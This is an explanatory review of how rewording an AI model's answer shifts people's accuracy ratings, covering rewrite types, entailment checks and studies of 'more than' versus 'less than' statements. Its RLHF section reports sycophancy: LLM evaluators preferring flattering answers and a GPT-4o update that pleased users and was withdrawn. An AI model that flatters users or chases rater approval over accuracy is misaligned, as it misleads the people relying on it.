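# How rewording the same AI answer changes people's judgements of its accuracy

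## What raters judge when they judge accuracy

Companies that build AI language models, and researchers who study them, often ask people to rate the accuracy of a model's answers. But people sometimes rate two wordings of the same fact differently. When they do, part of each score reflects the phrasing, so the ratings don't measure accuracy alone.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how a runoff election between two candidates, Alvarez and Brandt, turned out. The assistant answers: "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt. Alvarez's share was 61 percent." Here are four rewrites of that answer:

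- Active: "Alvarez outpolled Brandt. Alvarez's share was 61 percent."
- Passive: "Brandt was outpolled by Alvarez. Alvarez's share was 61 percent."
- Reversed comparison: "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez. Alvarez's share was 61 percent."
- Complementary percentage: "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt. Brandt's share was 39 percent."

The five versions are either all right or all wrong, whatever the official election count turns out to be. A rater asked to judge only accuracy therefore has no reason to score them differently.

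A sentence's *claim* is what it says about the world, apart from the words chosen to say it. Its *truth conditions* are the circumstances in which it is true, and two sentences with the same truth conditions cannot differ in accuracy. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the German logician Frege gave a test for this kind of sameness. Two sentences share what he called their conceptual content if the same conclusions always follow when each is combined with the same further premises. His example was an active sentence, in which the Greeks defeat the Persians at Plataea, and its passive counterpart. Frege granted that one might detect a slight difference in meaning between them. He wrote that speakers use the subject's place for whatever they want the listener to attend to. He could leave this emphasis out of a notation for proofs because it doesn't affect what follows from a sentence, but raters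 still encounter it when they read an answer.

A *meaning-preserving rewrite* is a rewording intended to leave the truth conditions unchanged, though it may fail to. The complementary percentage above preserves them only because there were two candidates and the percentages are shares of the valid votes. If they were shares of all ballots cast and 3 percent of ballots were spoiled, Alvarez could have 61 percent and Brandt 36. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* sets out a matching distinction from research on framing, the study of how presentation affects judgement. Equivalence framing describes identical facts from different sides, while emphasis framing picks out different facts, all of them true. An answer mentioning that Brandt carried the city centre would be emphasis framing, and raters could reasonably score it differently because it makes a different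 claim.

The *wording effect* is the average difference between the ratings of two rewrites of one claim:

wording effect = (mean rating of rewrite 1) − (mean rating of rewrite 2)

If raters give "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt" a mean of 82 out of 100 and "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez" a mean of 78, the wording effect is 4 points. We learn very little from a single rater who gives 90 to one and 70 to the other, because the same person might give those two scores to the same sentence on different days. Variation in one person's ratings of the same text is *rater noise*, and it can be large. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one rater had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a model's stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That is an extreme case, and a greeting gives a rater hardly anything to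 judge. A more ordinary figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons.

Noise is easy to mistake for a wording effect. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at harm ratings for three pairs of requests that they classed as equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. They attribute such gaps to surface wording, but no rater in that dataset scored an identical request twice, so nobody can tell how many of the gaps would have appeared without rewording. The equivalence is also debatable, because in their most striking pair one request involves ignoring a nuclear reactor's alarms and the other involves suppressing its automatic shutdown.

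### Four questions a rater may be answering

Studies of how people judge accuracy can look alike but ask at least four different questions: whether a statement is true, whether the rater agrees with it, whether it is credible, and which of two answers is better.

An answer to the first question is a *truth judgement*, which *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) defines as a person's subjective evaluation of whether a claim is true or false. In the study's procedure, which is typical of the field, participants read 37 short statements without context and marked each as "most likely true" or "most likely false". A pretest had shown that the statements were hard to judge as true or false.

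Agreement is a looser measure than a judgement of truth. In *More is easier?*, Skylark (2021) asked people how far they agreed with comparisons about the environment. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers and that he only wanted their opinions. Some of the statements had no factual answer, such as the claim that air quality should get more priority than soil pollution. Skylark points out that a true-or-false question implies that an objectively correct response exists, and that saying "true" may not be psychologically the same as saying "I agree".

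Answers to a question about credibility can reflect how competent the source seems, as well as the content. In their survey of earlier work, Bertram and colleagues note that people judge a statement more truthful when it comes from an expert. A person's general readiness to trust others seems to matter much less. It had no significant relationship with truth judgements across the three studies Bertram and colleagues ran, with 679 participants. The apparent source of an AI answer is a machine with a certain tone, and rewording the answer can change that tone without changing the claim.

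The fourth question, which answer is better, is the broadest, and wording is a good reason for choosing an answer here. A reader who prefers the active version of the election answer because they find it clearer has not made a mistake. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives the example of beef described as 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat. A shopper who likes the sound of the first label better has not made a mistake either, as long as they don't think that one label is true and the other false.

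Raters can have different reasons for their answers to each of the four questions, so rewording a text can change their answers to one without changing their answers to another. For example, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts by human authors with versions that a language model had rewritten. They generally preferred the rewritten versions for clarity and excitement, but they were split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human text and others strongly preferring the model's.

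Raters also sometimes prefer the less correct answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared people's choices between pairs of final answers with an automatic correctness score. The raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they agreed with the score 41 times and disagreed 16 times. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters mark specific errors in model outputs and a separate group score overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

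In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1,396 participants, "factual and informative" ranked second of seven attributes in stated importance, scoring 88.7 out of 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the 29,347 responses that those participants rated. But length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as measures computed from the text to stand in for the surveyed attributes. This shows that overall ratings reflect much besides accuracy, though it does not prove that raters ignored accuracy, because measures based on the text alone are a poor substitute for checking facts.

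A wording effect on one question may also appear on the others. Hoorens and Bruckmüller (2015), in *A cognitive fluency-based more-less asymmetry in comparative communication*, found that people like "more than" statements better than "less than" statements, agree with them more often and more often consider them true. Skylark took statements that had shown a wording effect on agreement, asked instead whether they were true, and still found the effect. With a different set of statements, about the land needed to produce various foods, he found no meaningful effect on truth judgements. So when one study finds an effect on agreement and another finds none on truth, the difference may come from the question or from the statements, and researchers can tell which only by holding one of them fixed.

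Raters who are asked specifically about factuality may still judge something else. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic, but they should have contained no more factual errors than the others, and the researchers had told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. The raters still gave them lower marks for factuality. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their specific judgements.

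The phrasing of the question can also matter. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, showed 451 people accurate and inaccurate headlines. Some people had to answer "to the best of your knowledge", and others had to say whether they "would consider" something. The phrasing affected how well people told the two kinds of headline apart when the questions were about sharing the headlines online, but not when they were about accuracy.

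### How ratings reach scores and training

To compare models, researchers average the ratings of each model's answers, or count how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's, and report the result. Suppose two models make exactly the same claims, but raters score one wording 5 points higher than an equivalent one. If the first model uses the favoured wording in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the first will average (0.7 − 0.3) × 5 = 2 points higher, which readers would mistake for a difference in accuracy.

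In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If wording affects people's ratings, the reward model could learn that effect, and the language model would then shift towards the favoured wording whether or not its claims improved. This is an inference from how the method works. Direct tests of wording effects on AI answers are scarce.

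There is evidence that models also learn raters' preferences for related features of style, and can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as evaluators preferred flattering, agreeable versions of answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, against roughly 50 percent for people. A well-known product failure had a similar source. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks that this, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept the model from just pleasing people. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. Agreeableness changes what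 an answer says, so this was not strictly a wording effect, but the ratings entered the model's training in the same way.

Developers now also train models with rewards based on results a program can check, such as whether a calculation is correct, which may make human ratings less important. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Where an automatic grader replaces people, its instructions often state the norm that human raters are supposed to follow. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses a grading prompt that instructs a language model to judge meaning and disregard phrasing, length and expressions of confidence.

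### Reworded answers and reworded questions

Two easily confused lines of research use the word "paraphrase". In one, people rate reworded answers, and differences in the ratings show how wording affects people's judgements. In the other, a model answers reworded questions. A researcher might ask "Did Alvarez win more votes than Brandt?" and then "Did Brandt win fewer votes than Alvarez?" A model's *paraphrase consistency* is the degree to which it gives the same answer to both.

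People have a different role in the second kind of study. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase questions and a second prompt to check whether each paraphrase asked and implied the same thing as the original. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators looked at 1,072 pairs of question wordings and decided whether the two in each pair "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched those of an automatic check in 96.9 to 98.0 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The annotators did not rate the accuracy of any answer, so the high agreement does not show whether raters treat equivalent answers alike.

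What counts as an error differs too. A model that answers yes to one of the Alvarez questions and no to the other must be wrong on one of them. In Skylark's first four experiments, each participant saw only one wording of each comparison, so nobody contradicted themselves. The inconsistency appeared only when he compared averages. The two problems can also occur together. If a model changes its answer when the question changes, and raters then score the answers, a difference in the scores may come from the claims, the wording or both.

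Paraphrase consistency often comes up alongside *accuracy* and *honesty*. A model is accurate when what it says is true, and honest when it says what it holds to be true and doesn't create false impressions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests presented as measuring honesty measure accuracy instead. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises their test as first eliciting what a model holds to be true, then checking whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. By that standard, a model that wrongly holds that Brandt won the runoff, and says so, is honest but inaccurate.

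## Writing rewrites and checking that they mean the same

A rewrite that changes the claim can't reveal a wording effect, because raters who score it differently may simply be right. Much of the work in a study of wording therefore comes before anyone rates anything, and it goes in this order:

1. Isolate one claim in the AI's answer.
2. Choose one kind of change.
3. Rewrite the claim and leave the rest of the answer alone.
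4. Check that the rewrite means the same as the original and sounds natural.
5. Discard the rewrites that fail.

Separating an AI answer into single claims matters because answers often contain several, and one accuracy score for the whole answer doesn't show which claim the rater doubted. Changing one feature at a time matters because if a rewrite makes a sentence passive and also replaces its verb, nobody can tell which change affected the ratings.

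Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance with Causal Tracing*, studied whether grammar alone can shift the political opinions that language models express. They started with 239 policy statements used in voting advice applications and had a language model rewrite them under unusually strict rules, with separate instructions for each kind of change. For the passive, the model had to keep every participant, name, number, tense and quantifier (a word of quantity such as "every" or "two"), and it had to name who was acting if the original did. The model could mark a change as not applicable when it didn't fit the sentence. The researchers then checked every rewrite by hand.

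Small changes still got through. One of Huang and colleagues' published examples is "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." The rules required "a" to stay "a", but the rewrite begins "It is the vaccination certificate that", as if a particular certificate had already been mentioned. The passive version omits the article. Neither slip changes the policy much, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in meaning may remain in their data. But strict rules and a manual check left these slips even in published examples, so a looser procedure will probably leave more.

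### Where each kind of change goes wrong

Changing a sentence from active to passive can change its meaning when it contains two quantifiers, such as "everyone" and "two". "Everyone here speaks two languages" is true of an office where one person speaks Greek and Turkish and another speaks Hindi and French. "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" most naturally means that the whole staff speaks the same two languages. Linguists call this a difference in quantifier scope. Sentences with names in place of the quantifiers, such as "Alvarez outpolled Brandt", don't have this problem.

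The passive also makes it easy to leave out who acted. "The manufacturer recalled the heaters" becomes "The heaters were recalled", which would also be true if a regulator had recalled them.

**Reversed comparisons.** "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt" and "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez" mean the same thing. "Brandt did not win more votes than Alvarez" means something different, because it would also be true after a tie. Percentages can change when a comparison is reversed. If plan A costs $150 and plan B costs $100, plan A costs 50 percent more than plan B, but plan B costs a third less than plan A.

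**Complementary percentages.** Rounding can make a success rate and a failure rate inconsistent, even when both are shares of the same total. Suppose a drug helped 25 of 40 patients, or 62.5 percent, and an AI answer rounds this to 63. A writer who subtracts 63 from 100 will say the drug failed to help 37 percent, but the true figure is 37.5, which rounds to 38 by the same rule. It's safer to calculate both percentages from the original counts and keep the decimal.

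Linguists call sentences of the form **"It is X that"** and **"What X does is"** clefts. Unlike "Lead is contaminating the well", the cleft "It is lead that is contaminating the well" presupposes that something is contaminating the well, meaning that it takes this for granted and does not assert it. When negated, the plain sentence could describe a clean well ("Lead is not contaminating the well"), but the cleft still implies that something is contaminating it ("It is not lead that is contaminating the well"). The cleft also suggests that lead is the only contaminant, so raters who know that the well also contains arsenic have some reason to reject the cleft but none to reject the plain version. Similarly, "What the filter does is remove lead" suggests that the filter does nothing else, whereas "The filter removes lead" does not.

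Huang and colleagues turned verbs into nouns, for example changing "request" to "make a request for". This is usually harmless, but it can lose part of the meaning. Rewriting "The committee decided to close the plant" as "The committee made a decision on closing the plant" drops the outcome, because the second sentence would also be true if the committee had voted to keep the plant open.

### The entailment check

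One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Two sentences have the same truth conditions when each entails the other, so a checker has to test both directions. The checker first assumes that the original is true and tries to describe a situation in which the rewrite is false, then assumes that the rewrite is true and tries to describe one in which the original is false. If either attempt succeeds, the rewrite has changed the claim.

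A common mistake is to check entailment in only one direction. "John ate a chocolate cookie" entails "John ate a cookie", but the reverse doesn't hold, because John may have eaten a plain one. The recalled heaters example fails for the same reason. The active sentence entails the passive one, but the passive omits the agent, so it doesn't entail the active.

The check does not catch implied information, which is what a listener can reasonably infer from the choice of one wording over another. "Mary was able to solve the problem" leads most people to think that she solved it, though the sentence would also be true if she had decided not to try. Rewriting it as "Mary had the ability to solve the problem" passes the check in both directions, but readers are less likely to conclude that she solved it.

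It can also be hard to tell whether two sentences differ in their truth conditions or only in what they imply. For example, semanticists had long treated "most" and "more than half" as both true whenever a share exceeds 50 percent, but people use them differently. The linguist Stephanie Solt found that writers rarely use "most" for shares between 50 and 55 percent, and that its use peaks at around 80 to 85 percent. "Most Americans are female" is an odd way to report that 50.7 percent of Americans were female in 2008.

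On Solt's account, "most" and "more than half" are true in the same situations, but speakers typically use "most" for clear majorities, so listeners infer a clear majority when they hear it. Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, tested this by putting both phrases into negative sentences, where listeners usually stop drawing such inferences. For example, "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he didn't eat both, but if he did eat both, nobody would call "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" true. If "a clear majority" is only an inference, it should also disappear from "It is not the case that most of them are...", and people should judge that sentence the same way with "more than half" in place of "most".

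Participants saw a percentage and judged whether a sentence was true. The sentences used invented words ("Most of the birlers are enciad") so that nobody could rely on what they knew about the subject. Each person saw only one of the two phrases, in only one kind of sentence, and the researchers estimated the percentage at which that person's answers switched between "true" and "false". The first experiment had 165 participants after exclusions and the second had 235. These were the average thresholds:

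| Sentence | "More than half" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| "It is not the case that..." | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| "Each boy..." | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| "No boy..." | 48.6 | 54.8 |

Given the percentages used in the test, someone with a true threshold of 50 would score about 49, so the results for "more than half" matched its definition almost exactly. "Most" had a higher threshold throughout, including in the two negative sentences. Denić and Szymanik conclude that the two phrases have different truth conditions, and that the threshold for "most" is vague and varies with context.

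The result doesn't rule out Solt's kind of inference. One of two statistical analyses of the second experiment indicated that the gap narrowed in negative sentences, so an inference may add to a difference in meaning. Some earlier studies, in which people judged pictures of coloured dots, found no difference in truth conditions between the phrases. But people who design rewrites don't need to wait for linguists to settle this. Thresholds for "most" varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the "each boy" sentences, so some raters would probably call "most" false at 52 percent, and perhaps even at Alvarez's 61 percent, while accepting "more than half". Their scores would differ because they took the two sentences to make different claims.

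### How often rewriting fails

Huang and colleagues report how many of their 239 statements had a valid rewrite of each kind:

| Kind of change | Valid rewrites | Share of 239 |
|---|---|---|
| "What X does is" | 238 | 99.6% |
| "It is X that" | 236 | 98.7% |
| Active or passive | 194 | 81.2% |
| Verb to noun | 122 | 51.0% |

Many of the missing rewrites probably can't be written, because some sentences have no passive and many verbs have no matching noun phrase. The gaps still affect a rating study, because statements that have a passive may differ in other ways from those that don't. Comparing the mean rating of 194 passives with that of all 239 originals would mix the effect of wording with differences between the claims. When researchers discard a rewrite, they should also leave its original out of that comparison.

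A kind of change can also yield many rewrites without preserving the original meaning. Nearly every statement could be rewritten as a cleft, but clefts add presuppositions.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, counted failed paraphrases more directly. Their framework, AUGMENT, produces controlled paraphrases for testing language models. They had ChatGPT and DeepSeek write up to five paraphrases of each of 120 short passages from BBQ, a test of social bias. Annotators accepted a paraphrase only if it made the requested change, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 76 percent of ChatGPT's attempts to switch between active and passive voice, and 74 percent of DeepSeek's.

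Making several attempts at each passage improved the chance of getting an acceptable rewrite. DeepSeek wrote five voice changes per passage, and at least one was acceptable for 97 percent of passages. ChatGPT wrote about three on average, and at least one was acceptable for 83 percent. Researchers who want to keep as many claims as possible can generate several candidates for each claim and use one that passes.

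Annotators marked only 2 percent of ChatGPT's rejected voice changes as errors of meaning, but this figure is too low because of how they recorded errors. They gave each rejected paraphrase a single label, and failure to follow the instruction took priority over a change in meaning. ChatGPT often left out substantial parts of the longer passages, which the annotators counted as failing to follow the instruction, although these omissions also changed the meaning. In an example from a poster by Chataigner and colleagues, an unconstrained paraphrase turns "We couldn't start the board meeting on time" into "The commencement of the board meeting proved unattainable." The paraphrase leaves out "on time", so it describes a meeting that never began rather than one that began late.

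Annotation is slow, so the AUGMENT team also built automatic filters. These use parts of speech, the similarity of the two texts, and how predictable the new text is to a language model. The 2025 paper describes the filter's performance on voice changes as relatively good, but the poster's figures are much worse. For voice changes, annotators confirmed 42.6 percent of the filter's positive labels (precision), and the filter found 72.4 percent of the annotators' positive labels (recall). F1, which combines the two, was about 54 for voice changes and between 77 and 91 for the other four kinds of paraphrase. The poster adds that voice changes were difficult even for the annotators.

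Similarity scores are an unreliable test of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. "Alvarez outpolled Brandt" and "Brandt outpolled Alvarez" use exactly the same words, but they can't both be true. "Brandt was outpolled by Alvarez" looks less like the first sentence but means the same. A similarity filter can remove obvious failures before people look at the rest, but it can't replace the entailment check.

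### Passives that sound wrong

A rewrite can keep the original's truth conditions and still be bad English. For example, putting "The meeting lasted one hour" in the passive gives "One hour was lasted by the meeting". This is a poor test of whether people trust passives, because they may be reacting to the bad English. AI answers often include durations and prices, and verbs such as "last" and "cost" are among the hardest to put in the passive.

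Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, measured how much some verbs resist the passive, using 140 pairs of active and passive sentences built from 28 verbs. Ten of the verbs were ordinary ones such as "push" and "see", and linguists had described the other 18 as hard or impossible to put into the passive. Every passive sentence named its agent. The researchers recruited 84 English speakers and excluded 24 who had misjudged too many filler sentences. Participants rated each sentence on a slider from "completely unacceptable" (0) to "completely acceptable" (100), and nobody saw both versions of the same sentence.

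Active sentences averaged 88.5 and passive ones 66.4. This 22-point gap is larger than it would be for ordinary passives, since most of the verbs were chosen because they were suspected of working poorly in the passive. Scores dropped by 8.9 points for verbs of physical action such as "hit" and "carry", and by 61.9 for the duration verbs "last", "require" and "take". The linguists' list of verbs that work poorly in the passive also included "emit", "radiate" and two similar verbs, but their average drop was only 8.4 points.

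People also disagreed more about passives than about actives. Nearly everyone rejected "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech". When "required" replaced "lasted", the ratings fell into two clusters, and with "took" they were spread across the whole scale. So one researcher's judgement is not enough to decide whether a passive sounds natural. Before anyone rates accuracy, it's better to have a separate group rate how acceptable both sentences in each pair are, and to drop the pairs whose ratings differ widely.

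This won't remove the difference entirely. Even passives of ordinary action verbs scored lower. Leong and Linzen think this may be because the sentences appeared on their own, and a passive needs more support from context. An AI answer of several sentences may provide some of that support.

### Whether people agree that meaning has been preserved

If people have to check the rewrites, it matters whether another group would reach the same verdicts. As part of ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations from language research, Arvan and Parde (2025) repeated a 2021 study in which people saw a question and two computer-generated paraphrases of it, and chose the one that better kept the meaning. Four systems paraphrased 200 questions, and three people judged each pair.

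The four systems ranked in the same order as in the original study, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 57, compared with 58 in the original study, and the worst scored −45, compared with −39. In *ReproHum #0744-02*, Steen and Markert (2025), a second team, also found the study highly reproducible when they had extra material from the original researchers, but they had some reservations about the task.

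Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two options chosen about equally often, this means two raters picked the same paraphrase roughly 77 percent of the time. That is good enough for ranking systems over thousands of comparisons, but a researcher deciding whether to keep a particular rewrite needs more than one rater's judgement.

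The task was also easier than the one a wording study requires. Raters chose which paraphrase was closer to the original, but even the closer one could have changed the meaning, and they didn't have to decide whether any paraphrase was equivalent. To catch raters who weren't paying attention, the 2021 study mixed in paraphrases with a completely different meaning. A wording study could give its checkers a harder version of this test by planting faulty rewrites, such as ones that omit the agent or allow a tie that the original rules out.

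### A worked checklist

Suppose an AI assistant writes: "Commuters favour rail: of the 200 surveyed, 123 liked the train more than the bus, probably because it was cheaper."

The sentence contains a general claim about commuters, a survey result and a guess at the cause. Only the survey result is precise enough to check against a record, so the claim to isolate and rewrite is "Of the 200 commuters surveyed, 123 liked the train more than the bus."

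The table applies several kinds of change to this one claim to show where each succeeds or fails. A real study would apply one kind to many claims.

**Check.** At least two people should look independently for a situation in which one version is true and the other false.

| Change | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparison | "Of the 200 commuters surveyed, 123 liked the bus less than the train." | Keep. Each version entails the other. |
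| Passive | "The train was liked more than the bus by 123 of the 200 commuters surveyed." | Same truth conditions, but test how it sounds. "Like" belongs to a group of verbs that lost more in the passive than action verbs did in Leong and Linzen's ratings. |
| Complementary number | "Of the 200 commuters surveyed, 77 liked the bus more than the train." | Discard. Some of the 77 may have liked both equally. |
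| "It is X that" | "It was the train that 123 of the 200 commuters surveyed liked more than the bus." | Discard if the survey also covered trams, because this version suggests that only the train beat the bus. |
| Verb to noun | "Of the 200 commuters surveyed, 123 had a greater liking for the train than for the bus." | Same truth conditions, but stiff. Test how it sounds. |
| "Most" for the number | "Most of the 200 commuters surveyed liked the train more than the bus." | Discard. The count has gone, and at 61.5 percent raters may disagree about "most". |

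The complementary version can be corrected to "Of the 200 commuters surveyed, 77 did not like the train more than the bus." This is true in the same cases as the original, but it adds a negation. If raters scored it lower, the cause could be the switch to the smaller number or the word "not", so this version is suitable only for a study of negation.

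## Reversed comparisons and complementary percentages

Psychologists have studied reversed comparisons and complementary percentages more thoroughly than most other kinds of rewrite. In most experiments on comparisons, people found the "more" version more believable. In several experiments on percentages, they found the version about the bad outcome more believable. Both effects can be large, but they disappeared when researchers changed the statements.

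The participants in these experiments read short statements rather than AI answers. The statements came with no evidence, and some researchers told participants not to look anything up. The results therefore apply better to raters who work from memory than to those who check each fact.

### "More than" and "less than"

Hoorens and Bruckmüller gave people 12 statements comparing men and women, such as that men are more likely than women to own a pet fish, and asked whether each was true. They chose topics on which market research had found no difference between men and women, so every statement was false. Half of each person's statements used "more" and half used "less". People wrongly judged 42 percent of the "more than" statements true, but only 30 percent of the "less than" statements.

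In another of their experiments, one group rated its agreement with 20 "more than" statements about men and women, and a second group rated the "less than" versions. Mean agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.08 for the "more than" statements and 3.56 for the "less than" versions. The gap was about the same whether or not a statement fitted a stereotype, and whether the trait was desirable or undesirable.

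Skylark ran nine online studies to find out whether the effect would appear with topics other than gender. The 5,643 participants all spoke English as their first language.

| Study | People | Statements and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433 | 10 about the environment, agreement from 1 to 7 | "More" 4.00, "less" 3.42 |
| 2 | 434 | 10 others about the environment, agreement | "More" higher |
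| 3 | 432 | 12 about land used by foods, true or false | No meaningful difference |
| 4 | 431 | Study 1's topics, true or false | "More" 54% true, "less" 38% |
| 5 | 538 | Study 1's statements, half the people warned about odd wording | "More" higher, warning made little difference |
| 6 | 511 | As Study 5, with a stronger and repeated warning | "More" higher, warning made little difference |
| 7 | 537 | Study 1's statements, timed, then overall agreement and overall truth, each from 1 to 7 | Average of the two ratings: "more" 4.50, "less" 3.99 |
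| 8 | 1,059 | One of Study 2's statements each, timed, agreement | "More" 4.29, "less" 3.79 |
| 9 | 1,268 | One of Study 3's statements each, timed, true or false | "More" 59.2% true, "less" 61.1% |

Skylark did not preregister any of these studies, which means he hadn't committed in advance to particular predictions or analyses. But he analysed the data in several ways, and the results hardly changed.

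In Study 1, the effect appeared for all ten topics. One possible explanation was that people link the word "more" with larger numbers, or with the right-hand side of the screen, where the "agree" options were. To test this, half the participants in Study 2 used a reversed scale, from "strongly agree" at 1 to "strongly disagree" at 7. Reversing the scale made almost no difference. Each person in Study 2 also saw a mixture of "more" and "less" statements, so the effect doesn't depend on reading "less than" ten times in a row.

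In both groups of Study 4, Skylark also randomly varied the direction of each comparison, so some people read that water pollution is more harmful than air pollution and others read the reverse. These claims contradict each other, so if everyone's beliefs were consistent, the percentages of people calling each one true would add up to at most 100. With "more", they added up to about 108 percent on average, which means that at least some people would have said "true" to either claim. With "less", they added up to about 76 percent. The missing 24 percent may have thought that the two things were equally harmful, or may have rejected the sentence because of its wording.

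Skylark doesn't know why the land statements behaved differently, but he has two suggestions. The first is that "less" can imply that both amounts are small. "Air pollution is less harmful than water pollution" may suggest that neither does much harm, so people who think both are serious would be inclined to reject it. Nobody expects a kilogram of food to take up much land, so saying that one food needs less land than another doesn't suggest anything people would dispute. Skylark cites some evidence for this kind of effect from Choplin (2010), who found that people judged someone to be heavier after reading a comparison that used "fatter" than after the same comparison with "thinner".

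His second suggestion is that people knew so little about land use that they were guessing. In Study 3 they said "true" to true statements only about 10 percentage points more often than to false ones. But a lack of knowledge alone can't remove the effect, because wording affected people's answers to questions like which sex owns more pet fish, which few people can know much about. Neither Skylark nor Hoorens and Bruckmüller tested the first suggestion directly.

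In a later study, Lux, Bruckmüller and Hoorens (2024) asked people to rate statements with and without a comparison, such as "Women are braver than men" and "Women are brave", for truth and acceptability. People judged statements about good traits to be truer and more acceptable without the comparison, but they judged stereotypes about age groups to be truer when the comparison was explicit. The researchers attributed the first result to a norm of speaking positively about people and the second to ease of reading.

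Shortening an AI model's answer from "Women are braver than men" to "Women are brave" changes the claim, because the shorter version would still be true if men were just as brave. Any resulting difference in people's judgements is therefore not a wording effect in the sense used here.

### Why similar shifts can have different effect sizes

Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread:

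d = (mean for "more" − mean for "less") ÷ standard deviation

Skylark reports d = 1.10 for Study 1, which most psychologists would call a very large effect. The means and standard deviations in Study 8 give a d of only about 0.3. But the wording moved people by about half a point on the seven-point scale in both studies, as it did in Hoorens and Bruckmüller's study of agreement:

| Study | Ratings behind each person's score | Difference in points | Standard deviation | d |
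|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoorens and Bruckmüller, agreement | 20 | 0.52 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Skylark, Study 1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| Skylark, Study 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0.32 |

The values of d differ because the standard deviations do. In Study 1, a person's score was the average of ten ratings. Someone who strongly agreed with one statement and strongly disagreed with another got a score near the middle, so the scores varied much less than single ratings would. If a person's ten ratings are unrelated, averaging them divides the standard deviation by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. The standard deviation of single ratings in Study 8 was 1.57, and dividing that by 3.16 gives 0.50, close to the 0.53 that Skylark found in Study 1.

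Dividing Study 1's difference by the spread of single ratings instead gives 0.58 ÷ 1.57 = 0.37, which is much closer to Study 8's 0.32. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different statements.

Anyone comparing studies of wording should therefore look first at the difference in scale points, and check what went into each person's score before comparing values of d. On a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, differences of 0.50 and 0.58 are about 8 and 10 percent of the range. If people used a 100-point accuracy scale in the same way, rewording a comparison would move the average by about 8 to 10 points.

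### Warnings and reading time

Hoorens and Bruckmüller think "more than" statements have an advantage because people find them easier to read and understand, and take this ease, or *fluency*, as a sign that a statement is true. People use "more" more often than "less", so it is more familiar. If this explanation is right, telling people to ignore how easy a sentence is to read should reduce the effect.

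In their last experiment, Hoorens and Bruckmüller warned one group that some of the "less than" statements might seem strangely worded. This group agreed with the statements more than an unwarned "less than" group did, but not as much as a group that read the "more than" versions. Each group had only about 40 people, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = .037). The researchers didn't warn anyone reading "more than" statements. The warning might have raised agreement with those too, leaving the gap unchanged.

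Skylark added the missing group and tested far more people, 1,049 across two studies. In Study 5 he asked participants to focus on what the statements meant rather than how easy they were to read. In Study 6 he told them that ease of reading is known to influence people's evaluations, and he repeated the instruction above every statement. The gap between "more" and "less" hardly changed in either study. Most people remembered the warning afterwards, and excluding those who got the memory question wrong made no difference. So instructing raters to disregard phrasing probably won't remove the effect.

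In Studies 7 and 8, Skylark found that people spent longer reading statements with "less" than statements with "more". The typical time for ten statements was 54.6 seconds with "less" and 46.5 seconds with "more". For a single statement, it was 7.36 seconds with "less" and 6.34 seconds with "more". (One sentence in the discussion of Study 7 mistakenly says that people spent longer on the "more than" statements.) In Study 9, which used the land statements, wording had no reliable effect on either reading time or truth judgements, which fits the fluency explanation.

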